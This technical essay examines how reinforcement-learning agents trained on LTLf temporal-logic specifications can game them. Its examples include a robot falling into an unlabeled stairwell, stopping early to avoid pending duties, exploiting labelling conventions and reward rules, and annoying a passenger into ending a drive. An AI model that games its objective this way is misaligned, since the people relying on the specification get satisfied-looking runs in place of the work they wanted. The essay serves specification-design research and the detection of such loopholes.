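A trained agent can satisfy a prefix-closed formula while accomplishing little, even without stopping early. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports experiments in a grid world with bombs and goals, in which a policy learns from recorded runs and a weight sets how strongly training enforces the formula. The policy was a Decision Transformer, a neural network that generates a run as a sequence. With G ¬bomb as the formula and a weight of 0.6, the policy avoided every bomb, and so always satisfied the formula, but it never reached a goal.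 The paper calls it "overly conservative". When the formula also included F goal, the same weight again produced a policy that avoided bombs and reached no goal, which now violated the formula. A weight of 0.8 produced policies that avoided bombs and reached goals. None of these policies exploited early termination. Only bombs and goals end an episode before its time limit, so the policies that reached neither ran to the limit.

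### When the two kinds mix

Most specifications that people want for a robot contain both an "always" and an "eventually". The delivery clause, G(¬request ∨ F delivered), has an until inside a release, so neither induction applies to it. The table shows whether each formula would hold if a seven-step run ended at each step. The label sets, from step 0 to step 6, are { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock}, { }, {hazard}.

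| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | T | T | T | T | T | T | F |
| F dock | F | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| G(request → F delivered) | T | F | F | T | T | T | T |
| G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered) | T | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| G ¬hazard ∧ F dock | F | F | F | F | T | T | F |
| G F dock | F | F | F | F | T | F | F |

The delivery clause fails only if the run ends between a request and its delivery. Under the robot's full specification, in the fourth row, the good times for the agent to end the episode are therefore at the start of the day and between each delivery and the next request.

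We can quickly check whether an agent could satisfy its specification by ending the episode at the very start by evaluating the specification on a one-step trace. Li and colleagues show that the temporal operators disappear on such a trace: X φ is false, WX φ is true, and both φ U ψ and φ R ψ reduce to ψ. The robot's specification becomes ¬hazard ∧ (¬request ∨ delivered), which is true in any starting position with no hazard and no waiting customer.

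If a formula contains an unconditional "eventually", as in the fifth row, the agent has to do something before it can benefit from ending the episode. Eight of the nine formulas that Bacchiani uses to audit trained agents contain one, such as reaching a goal or completing a drop-off. The ninth, for a water tank controller, has only "always" clauses: the tank must neither overflow nor run low, and after opening or closing the valve, the controller must leave it in that position for two more steps. The formula expresses this wait with strong next, so a run that ends directly after a switch violates it, while a run that ends before any switch satisfies it if the water level has stayed within bounds. The controller could not exploit this because its episodes had a fixed length, but an agent could if the simulator let it end the episode.

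The environment can also turn a mixed formula into an extension-closed one. In the bomb world, reaching a goal ends the episode, and a goal cell is never a bomb cell. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that G ¬bomb ∧ F goal is then equivalent to ¬bomb U goal. No bomb can follow the goal, so an agent that has satisfied the formula doesn't need to stop early to keep it satisfied.

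### Patrols that end at the dock

The last row of the table shows the largest change of meaning between infinite and finite traces. On a finite trace, G F dock ("always eventually dock"), a natural way to write a patrol duty, only requires the robot to finish at its dock. The formula requires F dock to be true at every step, and at the last step F dock is true only if the robot is at the dock then. If it is, F dock is also true at every earlier step. F G dock ("eventually always dock") reduces to the same condition. If dock holds from some step to the end, it holds at the last step, and if it holds at the last step, it holds from that step to the end.

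De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that no direct nesting of "eventually" and "always" is meaningful in LTLf, whereas on infinite traces such alternations can differ in meaning up to three levels deep.

A robot can satisfy the patrol specification G F dock with a single visit, by ending the run at the dock. It could even start there and switch itself off. But a robot that keeps circling a loop of ten squares, one of them the dock, satisfies the formula only one time in ten if an outside clock stops the run at a random moment. With two stations, the specification G F station1 ∧ G F station2 cannot be satisfied, because the robot would have to be in both places at the last step.

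A condition between the two operators does not always prevent the collapse to the last step. Artale and colleagues give the example of a rule that every reviewer must reach a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually be evaluated. On finite traces, the rule only requires that whatever is under review at the last moment be evaluated at that moment. The same happens with F G(request → F delivered), which the robot's designer might write to allow a settling-in period before every request must lead to a delivery. On a finite trace, this formula reduces to request → delivered at the last step, so a robot that ignores every request still satisfies it if there is no request at that step.

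### A test on the automaton

Sorting by operators gives a quick answer for pure cases and none for mixed ones. The formula's deterministic automaton settles both, and the procedure is mechanical:

1. Translate the formula into its automaton and mark the accepting states.
2. Search backward from the rejecting states to find every state from which some continuation of the trace leads to rejection.
3. List the accepting states that the search has found.
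4. For each state on the list, ask whether the agent can end the run there, meaning that the monitor is in that state after it has read the last label set.

The list contains every state in which stopping can raise the satisfaction probability. Stopping in a rejecting state fails the specification. If an accepting state cannot lead to a rejecting one, the agent will satisfy the specification whether or not it stops. Stopping can therefore help only in an accepting state that can still lead to a rejecting one. De Giacomo and colleagues mark these states as temporarily true. Their "colored" automaton labels each state with one of the four monitoring verdicts, so a designer who already uses such a monitor can get the list from it.

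The automaton for the robot's specification is the delivery monitor, with states *clear* and *owing*, plus a third state, *failed*. A hazard leads from either of the first two states to *failed*, and no transition leaves *failed*. Only *clear* is accepting, and the automaton can move from it to either of the other states in one step, so the list contains only *clear*. The stairwell has no label, so a fall doesn't change the monitor's state. When the monitor is in *clear*, the robot can therefore end the run there if it can reach the stairs without meeting a hazard or a new request on the way.

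The gain from stopping early depends on how many requests remain, because each one the robot takes on lowers its chance of satisfying the specification. The careful robot, which answers each request with probability 0.95, has a 36 percent chance of answering all 20 requests in a day. If it plans to leave after the tenth delivery, its chance of satisfying the specification rises to 60 percent, and if it plans to leave after the first, to 95 percent.

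The test also detects that weak next in the alarm formula lets the robot end the episode during a duty that has already begun. The state in which the alarm is on and the robot has yet to respond is accepting under weak next, so it goes on the list, but rejecting under strong next. For the robot's main specification, the listed states only let the robot stop before the next duty arrives.

Ending the run is different from continuing it without triggering a conditional duty. In Bacchiani's frozen-lake example, one eight-move path to the goal crosses a square that triggers a duty to visit a reset square, while another path of the same length goes around the triggering square.

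## What does the specification see after a crash?

The automaton test requires a fully labelled trace. When the robot falls down the stairs, the simulator only reports a terminal state and stops, so someone has to decide which labels belong at the end of the trace. Researchers in planning, verification and process modelling use different conventions for this, and the same fall can satisfy a specification under one convention and violate it under another.

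Suppose the robot has a seventh proposition, *safe*, which is true whenever it stands on dry, level floor. On every square the robot can drive across, exactly one of *safe* and *hazard* is true. The stairwell has neither label, because the designer forgot it. Now take two runs:

- **Fall.** Someone requests a parcel and the robot drives into the stairwell. The labels are {safe}, {safe, request}, and then { } for the stairwell.
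- **Dock.** The robot delivers the parcel, drives to its dock and switches itself off there, which also ends the episode. The labels are {safe}, {safe, request}, {safe, delivered}, {safe, dock}.

| Convention | Fall: G ¬hazard | Fall: G safe | Fall: G(request → F delivered) | Dock: G safe | Dock: G F dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without reading the terminal state's label | T | T | F | T | F |
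| Stop after reading it | T | F | F | T | T |
| Repeat it forever | T | F | F | T | T |
| Follow it with empty labels forever | T | F | F | F | F |
| Accept if any beginning of the trace satisfies the formula | T | T | T | T | T |

If the designer labels the stairs *hazard*, the first column changes from T to F in the three middle rows. It stays T in the first row, where the monitor never reads the new label, and in the last, where the first step alone satisfies the formula. Without this label, a fall before any request satisfies the robot's full specification, G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered), under all five conventions.

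### Repeating the last label

A logic of infinite traces needs every run to go on forever, but a run that reaches a terminal state ends. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) states the usual assumption that a state with no available actions is given one that leads back to the same state. A robot that reaches the stairwell then stays there forever, producing the same label at every step.

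Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, study the same convention in planning. It fits there because planners usually assume that only the plan's actions change the world, so the last state persists once the plan is over. Bauer and Haslum prove that repeating the last label gives the same verdict as ordinary LTLf for every formula without a "next" operator. The added steps all have the same label as the last real step, so an "until" that succeeds at one of them already succeeds at the last real step. This is why the second and third rows of the table agree.

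Even over infinite traces, "always eventually" can still reduce to a condition on the last step. If switching off at the dock is a terminal state, the dock's label repeats forever, so one visit satisfies G F dock. As in LTLf, no run that ends can satisfy "always eventually" for two separate patrol stations.

Repeating the last label can change the verdict on formulas with "next". At the last step, X p is true exactly when p is true there, because the following step has the same label. For example, the rule might be G(alarm → X halt), with the alarm sounding on the last step. If the robot is standing still, the label {alarm, halt} repeats and the rule holds. If it is moving, the rule fails. Without the repeated label, both runs fail under strong next and pass under weak next.

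Repeating the last label also makes a single event recur forever. The rule G(delivered → ¬X F delivered) allows at most one delivery. If the episode ends when the robot hands over a parcel, the repeated label records a new delivery at every step, which breaks the rule. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) therefore recommends repetition where propositions describe the state of the world, and empty labels where they describe actions. Of the robot's propositions, *dock* and *halt* describe conditions that can last, while *request* and *delivered* describe events.

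### "Never in a hazard" and "always safe"

A designer could express the same safety requirement for the robot as G ¬hazard or as G safe. The two formulas are equivalent on the squares the robot drives across, so no test that stays on those squares can tell them apart. They differ when the label set is empty, which satisfies G ¬hazard because hazard is absent but violates G safe because safe is absent too.

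With the positive wording, the stairwell counts as a violation even though the designer never thought of it, and so would a lift shaft, a flat battery or any other ending that nobody labeled. All of these would count as safe with the negative wording.

The positive wording, G safe, separates the fall from the run that ended properly at the dock only if the monitor reads the terminal state's label and then either stops or repeats that label. If the monitor stops before it reads the stairwell's label, G safe holds on the fall as well. If the software adds empty labels after every run, G safe fails on all runs. A designer who saw that result would probably go back to G ¬hazard, which passes both the run to the dock and the fall.

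### Which state's label the monitor reads

Labeling the stairwell *hazard* helps only if that label reaches the monitor. In *LTL2Action*, the labelling function has the form L(s, a): it gives the propositions that hold in the current state s when the agent chooses action a. One step of training then runs as follows:

1. The robot is on the square next to the stairs and chooses to drive forward.
2. The software progresses the formula with the label of that square and that action.
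3. The simulator moves the robot into the stairwell.
4. The stairwell is a terminal state, so the episode ends.

The software would read the stairwell's label only if the robot chose an action there, which the robot never does. The fall therefore never makes the formula progress to false, so the designer's correction has no effect.

Because L also depends on the action, the designer could attach *hazard* to the pair "next to the stairs, drive forward". That works if driving forward always ends in a fall. But if the robot drives along the edge and slips over it one time in twenty, the pair is the same whether or not the robot slips. *Hazard* is then either attached to the nineteen harmless passes as well or absent when the robot falls.

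Bacchiani avoids the problem by having the monitor read the label of the state the agent enters, and notes that this matters when transitions are random. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives each transition a label λ(s, a, s′), so a slip and a harmless pass can have different labels even when the robot starts on the same square and chooses the same action.

Reading the label of the state being left is common in work on infinite runs, where it does little harm. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines the combined model of environment and automaton this way, as do Shao and Kwiatkowska. One of its example objectives is to reach and stay in a goal region while never entering a trap. If the agent enters the trap, the automaton reads *trap* on the next transition, one step late. The label is lost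 only if the episode ends on arrival. A programmer who uses the combined model from a paper on infinite runs with a simulator that stops at terminal states can therefore lose the label, even though both parts work as described.

The same fault would make the monitor miss the goal's label if reaching the goal ended the episode. F goal would then never be satisfied, and the designer would find out because training would fail. Missing a *hazard* label instead raises the measured satisfaction probability, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

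### Letting the agent declare the task complete

In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) let the agent decide when the trace ends. They compute policies that maximise the probability of satisfying an LTLf formula when the transition probabilities are known. Paths in their model are infinite but LTLf formulas apply to finite traces, so they count a path as satisfying a formula if at least one finite prefix of the path does. They have in mind a system that "can declare its execution complete after satisfying its goals".

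One of their two methods builds that declaration into the model, so that existing tools for infinite traces can solve the problem:

1. Add a new state and an action *terminate*, available everywhere, that leads to the new state with probability 1. The agent can never leave it.
2. Add a proposition *alive*, true in every original state. Give the new state an empty label.
3. Translate the LTLf formula into an LTL formula that counts only the steps at which *alive* is true.
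4. Add the clause alive U G ¬alive, which requires the agent to terminate at some point.
5. Pass the enlarged model and the new formula to a standard tool, which finds the best policy.

Wells and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability in the enlarged model equals that in the original model under the one-beginning rule. A policy for the enlarged model can copy any policy for the original until the trace first satisfies the formula, then terminate. Conversely, a policy for the original model can copy any policy for the enlarged one and replace *terminate* with any available action, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo a success.

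The one-beginning rule suits tasks that have a natural point of completion. In the main series of grid-world tests, an agent must visit a number of places in any order while avoiding certain cells. It succeeds under this rule if it visits all the places before entering any forbidden cell, whatever it does afterwards. Similarly, a robot satisfies G ¬hazard ∧ F dock if it reaches its dock without entering a hazard on the way, which is a reasonable reading when the task is a single errand.

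Under this rule, any run that starts outside a hazard satisfies a bare "always" such as G ¬hazard at its first step. Every policy therefore has a satisfaction probability of 1, including one that drives onto the wet floor at the second step. The same holds for the robot's full specification if no customer is waiting at the start. The careful robot, which had a 36 percent chance of a perfect day, now scores 1, and so does a robot that ignores all 20 requests. In the enlarged model, terminating at once is an optimal policy, and the robot can do this with an action that the specification provides instead of using the stairs.

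More generally, the one-beginning rule makes any formula that holds on the first label alone as easy to satisfy as a tautology. Wells and colleagues had a related problem when looking for test formulas. Of more than 70 random pairings of a formula with a grid world, only one had a best probability of satisfaction strictly between 0 and 1. They explain that random formulas are often tautologies or impossible to achieve in the given model.

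The proposition *alive* means that the trace has not ended, even if the robot has crashed. It is true in all the original states, including the stairwell, so it stays true for a robot lying at the bottom of the stairwell until the robot takes the *terminate* action. A designer who wants a crash to count as a violation needs a separate proposition to mark it.

The other method of Wells and colleagues builds a finite automaton directly from the LTLf formula and combines it with the environment. This method scaled better. The tool's built-in translation to LTL automata ran out of memory on a task with ten places to visit, while the direct construction could handle up to 17. However, the printed definition gets the order of the labels wrong. As printed, the automaton starts by reading the label of the first state, and each transition then reads the label of the state being left, so the automaton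 reads the first label twice and every later one a step late. Having each transition read the label of the state the agent enters corrects both errors.

### Translating finite traces into infinite ones

The translation in the third step above comes from De Giacomo and Vardi, who used it to show that checking whether an LTLf formula can be satisfied takes no more than polynomial memory, as for LTL. They add a proposition *Tail*, which is confusingly true during the finite trace and false after it. The clauses Tail and Tail U G ¬Tail together ensure that the trace has at least one step and eventually ends. A function t then rewrites the formula:

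| LTLf formula | Translation into LTL |
|---|---|
| p | p |
| ¬φ | ¬t(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | t(φ) ∧ t(ψ) |
| X φ | X(Tail ∧ t(φ)) |
| φ U ψ | t(φ) U (Tail ∧ t(ψ)) |

The last row corrects a misprint in the 2013 paper, which leaves the left side of the "until" untranslated. Wells and colleagues print the clause correctly, with *alive* in place of *Tail*. Translating the left side matters for a formula such as (G safe) U dock, which is true on the finite trace {safe}, {safe, dock}. Without the translation, G safe would also require the robot to be safe at every step after the trace ends, and the formula would be false if the labels at those steps were empty.

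The other operators follow from these five rows. "Always" and weak next become conditional on the trace still running:

G φ becomes G(Tail → t(φ))

WX φ becomes X(Tail → t(φ))

"Eventually", by contrast, becomes F(Tail ∧ t(φ)), so the event must occur before the trace ends. The translation therefore always gives the same verdict as LTLf, and a robot that falls before the first request still satisfies its specification.

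Some software adds the end marker without changing the formula. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali trace this practice to a 2006 paper on DECLARE, a system for describing business processes by constraints. DECLARE appended an invisible closing activity to every process and then treated the constraints as ordinary LTL. They show that this is wrong in general and identify when it is correct. They call a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if every finite trace gets the same verdict whether it stops or continues forever with labels that contain only the end marker.

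A formula is insensitive exactly when it is equivalent to its own translation under the assumptions that the marker *end* eventually comes on, that it then stays on, and that all other propositions are false while it is on. A designer can check this with any tool that tests the validity of LTL formulas. If two formulas are insensitive, so are their negations and their conjunction.

The formulas F dock, G ¬hazard, ¬dock U delivered and the delivery clause are insensitive. The robot's full specification combines two of them, so it is insensitive too. G safe and G F dock are not, because both are false whenever empty labels follow the trace. This explains the fourth row of the table. However, insensitivity only means that two conventions agree, and under both, the early fall satisfies the robot's specification.

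De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali report that 17 of the 18 standard DECLARE patterns are insensitive, which helps to explain why the shortcut went unnoticed for so long. That count is slightly too high for the formulas as printed. The pattern called alternate precedence requires an *a* before every *b*, with no other *b* in between, and its formula is

(¬b W a) ∧ G(b → X(¬b W a))

On the finite trace {a}, {b}, this formula is false because strong next fails at the last step. If empty labels follow, the formula is true because a next step exists and *b* does not occur again. The alternate succession pattern contains the same clause and fails in the same way. Using weak next instead would fix both. Strong next has the same effect here as in the alarm rule.

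### Obligations that expire at random

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) removes the fixed end of the trace. In its geometric linear temporal logic, each temporal operator has a constant probability μ of expiring at every step. (The paper's tables use μ this way, but parts of its text use μ for the probability of continuing.) An "eventually" fails if it expires before its event happens, and an "always" succeeds if it expires before it is violated.

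Letting "always" expire after a while was meant to make specifications learnable. Suppose one action keeps an agent in a good state with probability exactly 1 and another does so with probability just below 1. Only the first can satisfy "stay in the good state forever", but no fixed number of trials is certain to tell the two apart. If the "always" expires, a small error in the estimated probabilities causes only a small error in the satisfaction probability.

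The agent does not choose when an operator expires, so it might seem unable to gain by stopping early. Consider again a robot with a 1 percent chance of entering a hazard at each step, and let G ¬hazard expire with probability 1 percent per step. Writing h for the chance of a hazard, the robot satisfies the formula with probability

(1 − h)μ / (h + μ − hμ)

which is just under 50 percent here. If the robot instead falls into the unlabeled stairwell and the software keeps evaluating, no hazard can ever occur. The "always" sooner or later expires, and the robot satisfies the formula with certainty. It cannot shorten the period of evaluation, but it can spend that period in a place where nothing counts against it.

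Whether the robot is rewarded for falling during training depends on how the software treats the terminal state. In Littman and colleagues' construction, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the specification reaches its accepting state. If the simulator stops when the robot falls, the "always" operator has usually not expired, so the robot gets nothing. If the simulator instead keeps the robot in the stairwell state, the operator eventually expires and the robot gets the full reward.

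Nested operators bring back a way to escape a duty that has already begun. In the delivery clause, the outer "always" and the inner "eventually" expire separately. If the "always" expires while a delivery is still outstanding, the construction accepts the run. Suppose a request has arrived and the robot never delivers. At each step, the "eventually" may expire, which fails the specification; if it does not, the "always" may expire, which satisfies it. With μ_G and μ_F as the two expiry probabilities, the robot passes with probability

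(1 − μ_F)μ_G / (μ_F + (1 − μ_F)μ_G)

If the "always" and the "eventually" each expire with probability 1 percent per step, a robot that ignores its customer passes about half the time. If the "always" expires with probability 10 percent per step instead, the robot passes 91 percent of the time. A designer can lower this chance by making the "always" last much longer than the "eventually". If their probabilities of expiring are 0.1 percent and 1 percent per step, the robot passes 9 percent of the time. But a longer "always" also exposes the robot to more requests and hazards before the evaluation ends, which makes an early fall into the stairwell more attractive.

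## When does the reward make ending the episode the best policy?

A robot that falls into the unlabeled stairwell before the first request satisfies its specification, but it will learn to fall only if the reward favors falling. Ending the run at a given step is best if the reward for ending it exceeds the expected total reward from continuing and acting optimally. A terminal state gives no further reward, so the reward for ending is often zero. In that case, ending is best exactly when the expected total from continuing is negative.

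### Plus one, minus one or zero

*LTL2Action* gives a reward of +1 when the formula is satisfied, −1 when it is falsified and 0 otherwise. The calculations below follow from this published rule, not from failures that Vaezipoor and colleagues report.

Suppose the robot's task is ¬hazard U dock, which means reaching the dock without entering a hazard on the way. Docking makes this formula true and entering a hazard makes it false. Let q be the probability that the robot docks safely, and suppose for now that every attempt ends in one of these two ways. Without discounting, the expected reward for trying is

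q · (+1) + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

If the robot falls into the stairwell instead, the formula is still undecided when the episode ends, and the reward is 0. Falling is therefore better whenever q is below one half. Say the way to the dock leads through several doorways, and the floor behind each one is wet with probability 20 percent, which the robot cannot see in advance:

| Doorways left | Chance of docking safely (q) | Expected reward for trying |
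|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.18 |

The robot should go on if three doorways are left but take the stairs if four are left, because the task is then too risky for the reward. This is true even though the robot has no pending obligation to escape and no misread label to exploit.

Some attempts run out of time without a decision. If f is the probability of entering a hazard, the expected reward for trying is then q − f, and falling is better when f is larger than q. A robot that docks 10 percent of the time, enters a hazard only 15 percent of the time and otherwise wanders until the time limit does better by falling.

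Discounting often raises the threshold, because failures often come sooner than successes and the +1 then shrinks more than the −1. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. If success takes k steps and failure comes after m steps, trying has an expected return of γᵏq − γᵐ(1 − q). With γ = 0.99, a dock 100 steps away and a wet floor 10 steps away, the robot needs a 71 percent chance of success before trying beats falling. If the wet floor is beside the dock instead, the two rewards are discounted almost equally and the threshold returns to about one half.

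If the specification is only an "always" formula, such as G ¬hazard, ending the episode is better than working at any nonzero risk of entering a hazard. No finite run can confirm the formula, so the robot never receives the +1, and its expected reward for continuing is minus the probability of ever entering a hazard. At a risk of 1 percent per step, a hundred steps of work have an expected reward of −0.63 without discounting. Even at a risk of one in a million per step, the expected reward is below the 0 that the robot gets by falling down the stairs. Standing still also earns 0 if it is perfectly safe, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer falling to standing still, but it favors both over working.

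*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives G up as the goal of Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the usual simulator, the episode also ends if the cart leaves its track. Under the *LTL2Action* rule, an agent that drops the pole would get −1, but one that drives off the track with the pole still upright would get 0.

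For formulas that no finite run can settle, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest giving an appropriate reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million. If the robot gets +1 for surviving that long and there is no discounting, continuing is again worth 2q − 1, where q is now the chance of a million safe steps. For q to exceed one half, the risk per step must be below about one in 1.4 million. With γ = 0.99, a reward a million steps away is worth practically nothing at the start, so the agent again effectively faces only a penalty.

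The wording of the rule can also lead to an implementation error. Vaezipoor and colleagues first state it in terms of whether the labels so far satisfy the formula or its negation, but they implement it by progression, which decides the formula only when no continuation could change the result. Under ordinary LTLf, every finite trace satisfies either a formula or its negation. If a programmer used an LTLf evaluator instead of progression, the formula would never be undecided, and every episode would end after one step. The reward would be +1 for G ¬hazard if the robot starts on a dry floor and −1 for F dock if it starts away from the dock. Researchers still build on this construction; *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025), for instance, models its agent with the same combination of environment and progressed formula.

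### A cost for every step

Designers often subtract a little reward at each step to make the agent hurry. This penalty isn't part of the specification, but it can make ending the episode the best policy even for an agent that never fails.

Let each step cost c, and let the robot receive a bonus R when it completes its task after k steps. Without discounting, completing the task is worth

R − ck

With a penalty of c = 1 per step, a task that takes k = 30 steps, and a reward of R = 20 for completing it, the robot's total is −10, compared with 0 for ending the run at once. The robot does better not to start, even though it would certainly succeed. It should attempt the task only if the task takes fewer than R/c steps, which is 20 in this case. If it succeeds with probability q after the same 30 steps, the expected total falls to qR − ck.

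The stairs usually take some steps to reach as well. If they are five steps away, falling is worth −5, which is still better than −10. A penalty for falling changes the result only if it exceeds 5 from five steps away, or 10 from the edge of the stairwell. A penalty tuned on short errands may fail on long ones, because longer errands accumulate more negative reward while the penalty stays fixed.

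A penalty for each step also makes falling down the stairs better than waiting in the quiet corner. Without the penalty, both earn 0 under the *LTL2Action* rule. With a penalty of 0.001 per step and a limit of 200 steps, waiting loses 0.2 in total, while falling loses only 0.001 for each step needed to get there. If the robot can't finish its task, its best policy is then to end the episode as quickly as possible.

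A reward that penalizes every step can still avoid making an early end the best policy if every exit except success carries a large penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026), agents tune beams in a particle accelerator at CERN. An agent gets +100 when it reaches the target, which ends the episode, and a negative reward at every other step, which shrinks in bands as the agent gets closer. If it strays outside the range covered by the data, it gets a larger penalty and an observation showing which parameters are out of range. Straying therefore adds to the penalties the agent would be trying to escape.

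### Paying once or paying at every step

The same formula can make stopping early better or worse than continuing, depending on how often the software gives the reward. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, assign each formula a reward and give it at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. A run's total is the discounted sum of these rewards. Their main example is the delivery clause with coffee instead of parcels. They use LDLf, which is more expressive than LTLf, but the reward scheme is the same for both.

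An earlier version of the paper, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), also describes how to reward only complete traces. The designer adds an action *stop*, much like the *terminate* action of Wells and colleagues, which makes a new proposition *done* true. The agent then receives the reward for a formula only if *done* has become true. The printed conversion replaces each formula φ by done ∧ φ. Read literally, this tests *done* at the first step of the trace, where it is false, so a designer should write F done ∧ φ. Brafman and colleagues note that the best behavior under this scheme differs from the best behavior when rewards are given at each step. The agent gets no credit for a formula that was true earlier, and has to make as many formulas as possible true at the same moment.

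The seven-step run from the earlier table shows how large the difference is. Its labels are { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock}, { }, {hazard}, and the formula is the robot's full specification, G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered). Each column gives the total reward if the run ends at that step, with individual rewards of 1 and no discounting.

| Payment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
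| Once, at the end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If the software gives the reward only once, the robot already has the maximum at step 0 and can only lose it by continuing. The *stop* action lets it end the run without going to the stairwell. If the software gives a reward at every step, the total never falls as the run gets longer. For any formula and any discount factor, ending the run can at best tie with continuing if no later reward is negative and the terminal state gives zero reward. They tie after the hazard at step 6, because the formula can never be true again and the robot can earn no more reward.

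Rewarding each step removes the incentive to stop early, but the total no longer measures whether the run satisfies the specification. In the table, the full run violates the specification and collects 4, while the run that stops at once satisfies it and collects 1. An agent that maximises the sum may accept a small chance of a later violation in return for many rewarded steps now. It may also avoid finishing. If docking ends the episode with 50 rewarded steps remaining, the robot loses up to 50 by docking, and will stay away unless the bonus for docking is larger than that loss.

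The guarantee also fails when some rewards are negative. Adalat and Belardinelli add a rule for formulas that their software recognises as pure safety objectives. After a violation, the monitor outputs a fixed value ζ ≤ 0 for the rest of the trace, overriding the rewards from all other monitors. They want the rule to cover both failures that end the episode and failures that do not, such as a self-driving car running a red light.

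Those two kinds of failure are equally bad if ζ is zero. If ζ is negative, the failure that does not end the episode is worse, and the agent can avoid it by ending the episode. Suppose ζ = −1 and a car runs a red light with 200 steps left. Driving on carefully gives a total reward of −200, while crashing at the next step gives about −1. The car can't earn reward for good driving in the meantime, because the violation has turned off all the other monitors. The best policy after running the light is therefore to crash. This follows from the definition, and Adalat and Belardinelli do not report an agent that learned to do it. Setting ζ to zero avoids the problem.

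### Ending the episode as a penalty

Some methods end the episode on purpose whenever the agent breaks a rule. This penalizes the agent only if it would have earned positive total reward by continuing, which is the opposite of the condition under which ending early is the best policy.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, start from a constrained problem, in which an agent must maximise reward while keeping its total cost below a limit C. They turn it into an ordinary one as follows:

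1. Add a state that the agent can never leave.
2. Keep a running total b of the costs so far, and treat it as part of the state.
3. While b is at most C, let the environment work as before and pay the usual reward.
4. When b exceeds C, move the agent to the new state and pay a termination reward rₑ instead.

They prove that the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy for the constrained one if rₑ is low enough, which may require a negative value. Suppose the errand takes 30 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and a bonus of 20, and the robot can break the rule at the first step. With rₑ = 0, it breaks the rule to avoid a total of −10. As printed, the construction gives rₑ at every remaining step up to a fixed horizon, so with a horizon of 100 steps, even rₑ = −1 would make breaking the rule far worse than completing the errand. Software that gives rₑ only once, at termination,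 would need a value below −10 for the same effect.

The method's advantage is that an agent that stops at the first violation wastes no time exploring forbidden states. Sun and colleagues compare the worst-case regret (the reward lost while learning) of the constrained problem with that of the early-terminated one, when a violation means entering a forbidden set of states. The ratio is at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. With 1,000 states, 400 of them forbidden, the constrained problem's worst-case regret is at least 1.66 times as high. Their analysis assumes that the environment is deterministic. In an environment with chance events, if every useful route carries some risk of a violation, a low enough rₑ makes standing still the best policy.

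In Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, somebody outside the system ends the run, such as a passenger who has had enough of an autonomous car. The passenger's annoyance builds up from costs that the agent cannot see. If the costs so far add up to x, the chance of termination at that step is

1 / (1 + e^(b − x))

where b sets how patient the passenger is. With b = 5, the chance is 0.7 percent per step if the car has done nothing wrong, 12 percent once the costs reach 3, and 50 percent once they reach 5. The terminal state pays zero and every step before it pays between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains by annoying the passenger.

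The design depends on that range of rewards. Suppose a car earns 0.6 per step for 100 steps, or 60 in total, and a programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, perhaps to centre them around zero. If all episodes lasted 100 steps, every policy would lose 100 and the ranking would stay the same. But the passenger can end the drive early. The careful drive's total falls from 60 to −40, while a drive so unpleasant that the passenger ends it after five steps totals no less than −5. The best policy is now to make the passenger end the drive as soon as possible. The same holds for a reward that a monitor computes from a formula. Giving 0 for acceptance and −1 otherwise is equivalent to giving 1 and 0 only if the agent cannot change the length of the run.

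Lost future reward can be a strong force even if nobody attaches a penalty to it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches an agent and presses an emergency stop when it goes wrong, and the agent then learns from these interventions while staying close to its original policy. In one experiment the researchers set the reward for interventions to zero everywhere and only let each stop count as the end of the episode. The agent still learned to avoid interventions. It did so by abandoning the original policy, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's explanation is that an agent cannot collect the other terms of its objective once the episode is over, and that this loss outweighed everything else. (The researchers solved the problem by changing how the training code records the stop.)

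How much reward the agent loses by ending an episode also depends on the reward for the last step, which differs between current benchmarks. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists three simulated walking robots. In its version of HalfCheetah, the last step includes a penalty of −1. On Go1, the reward for the last step is zero. On Ant, the agent receives its usual bonus of 1 for being "healthy" even on the last step, minus some penalties for movement and contact. A designer who adds the same formula-based reward to all three would be adding it to a different reward for falling over in each.

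### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

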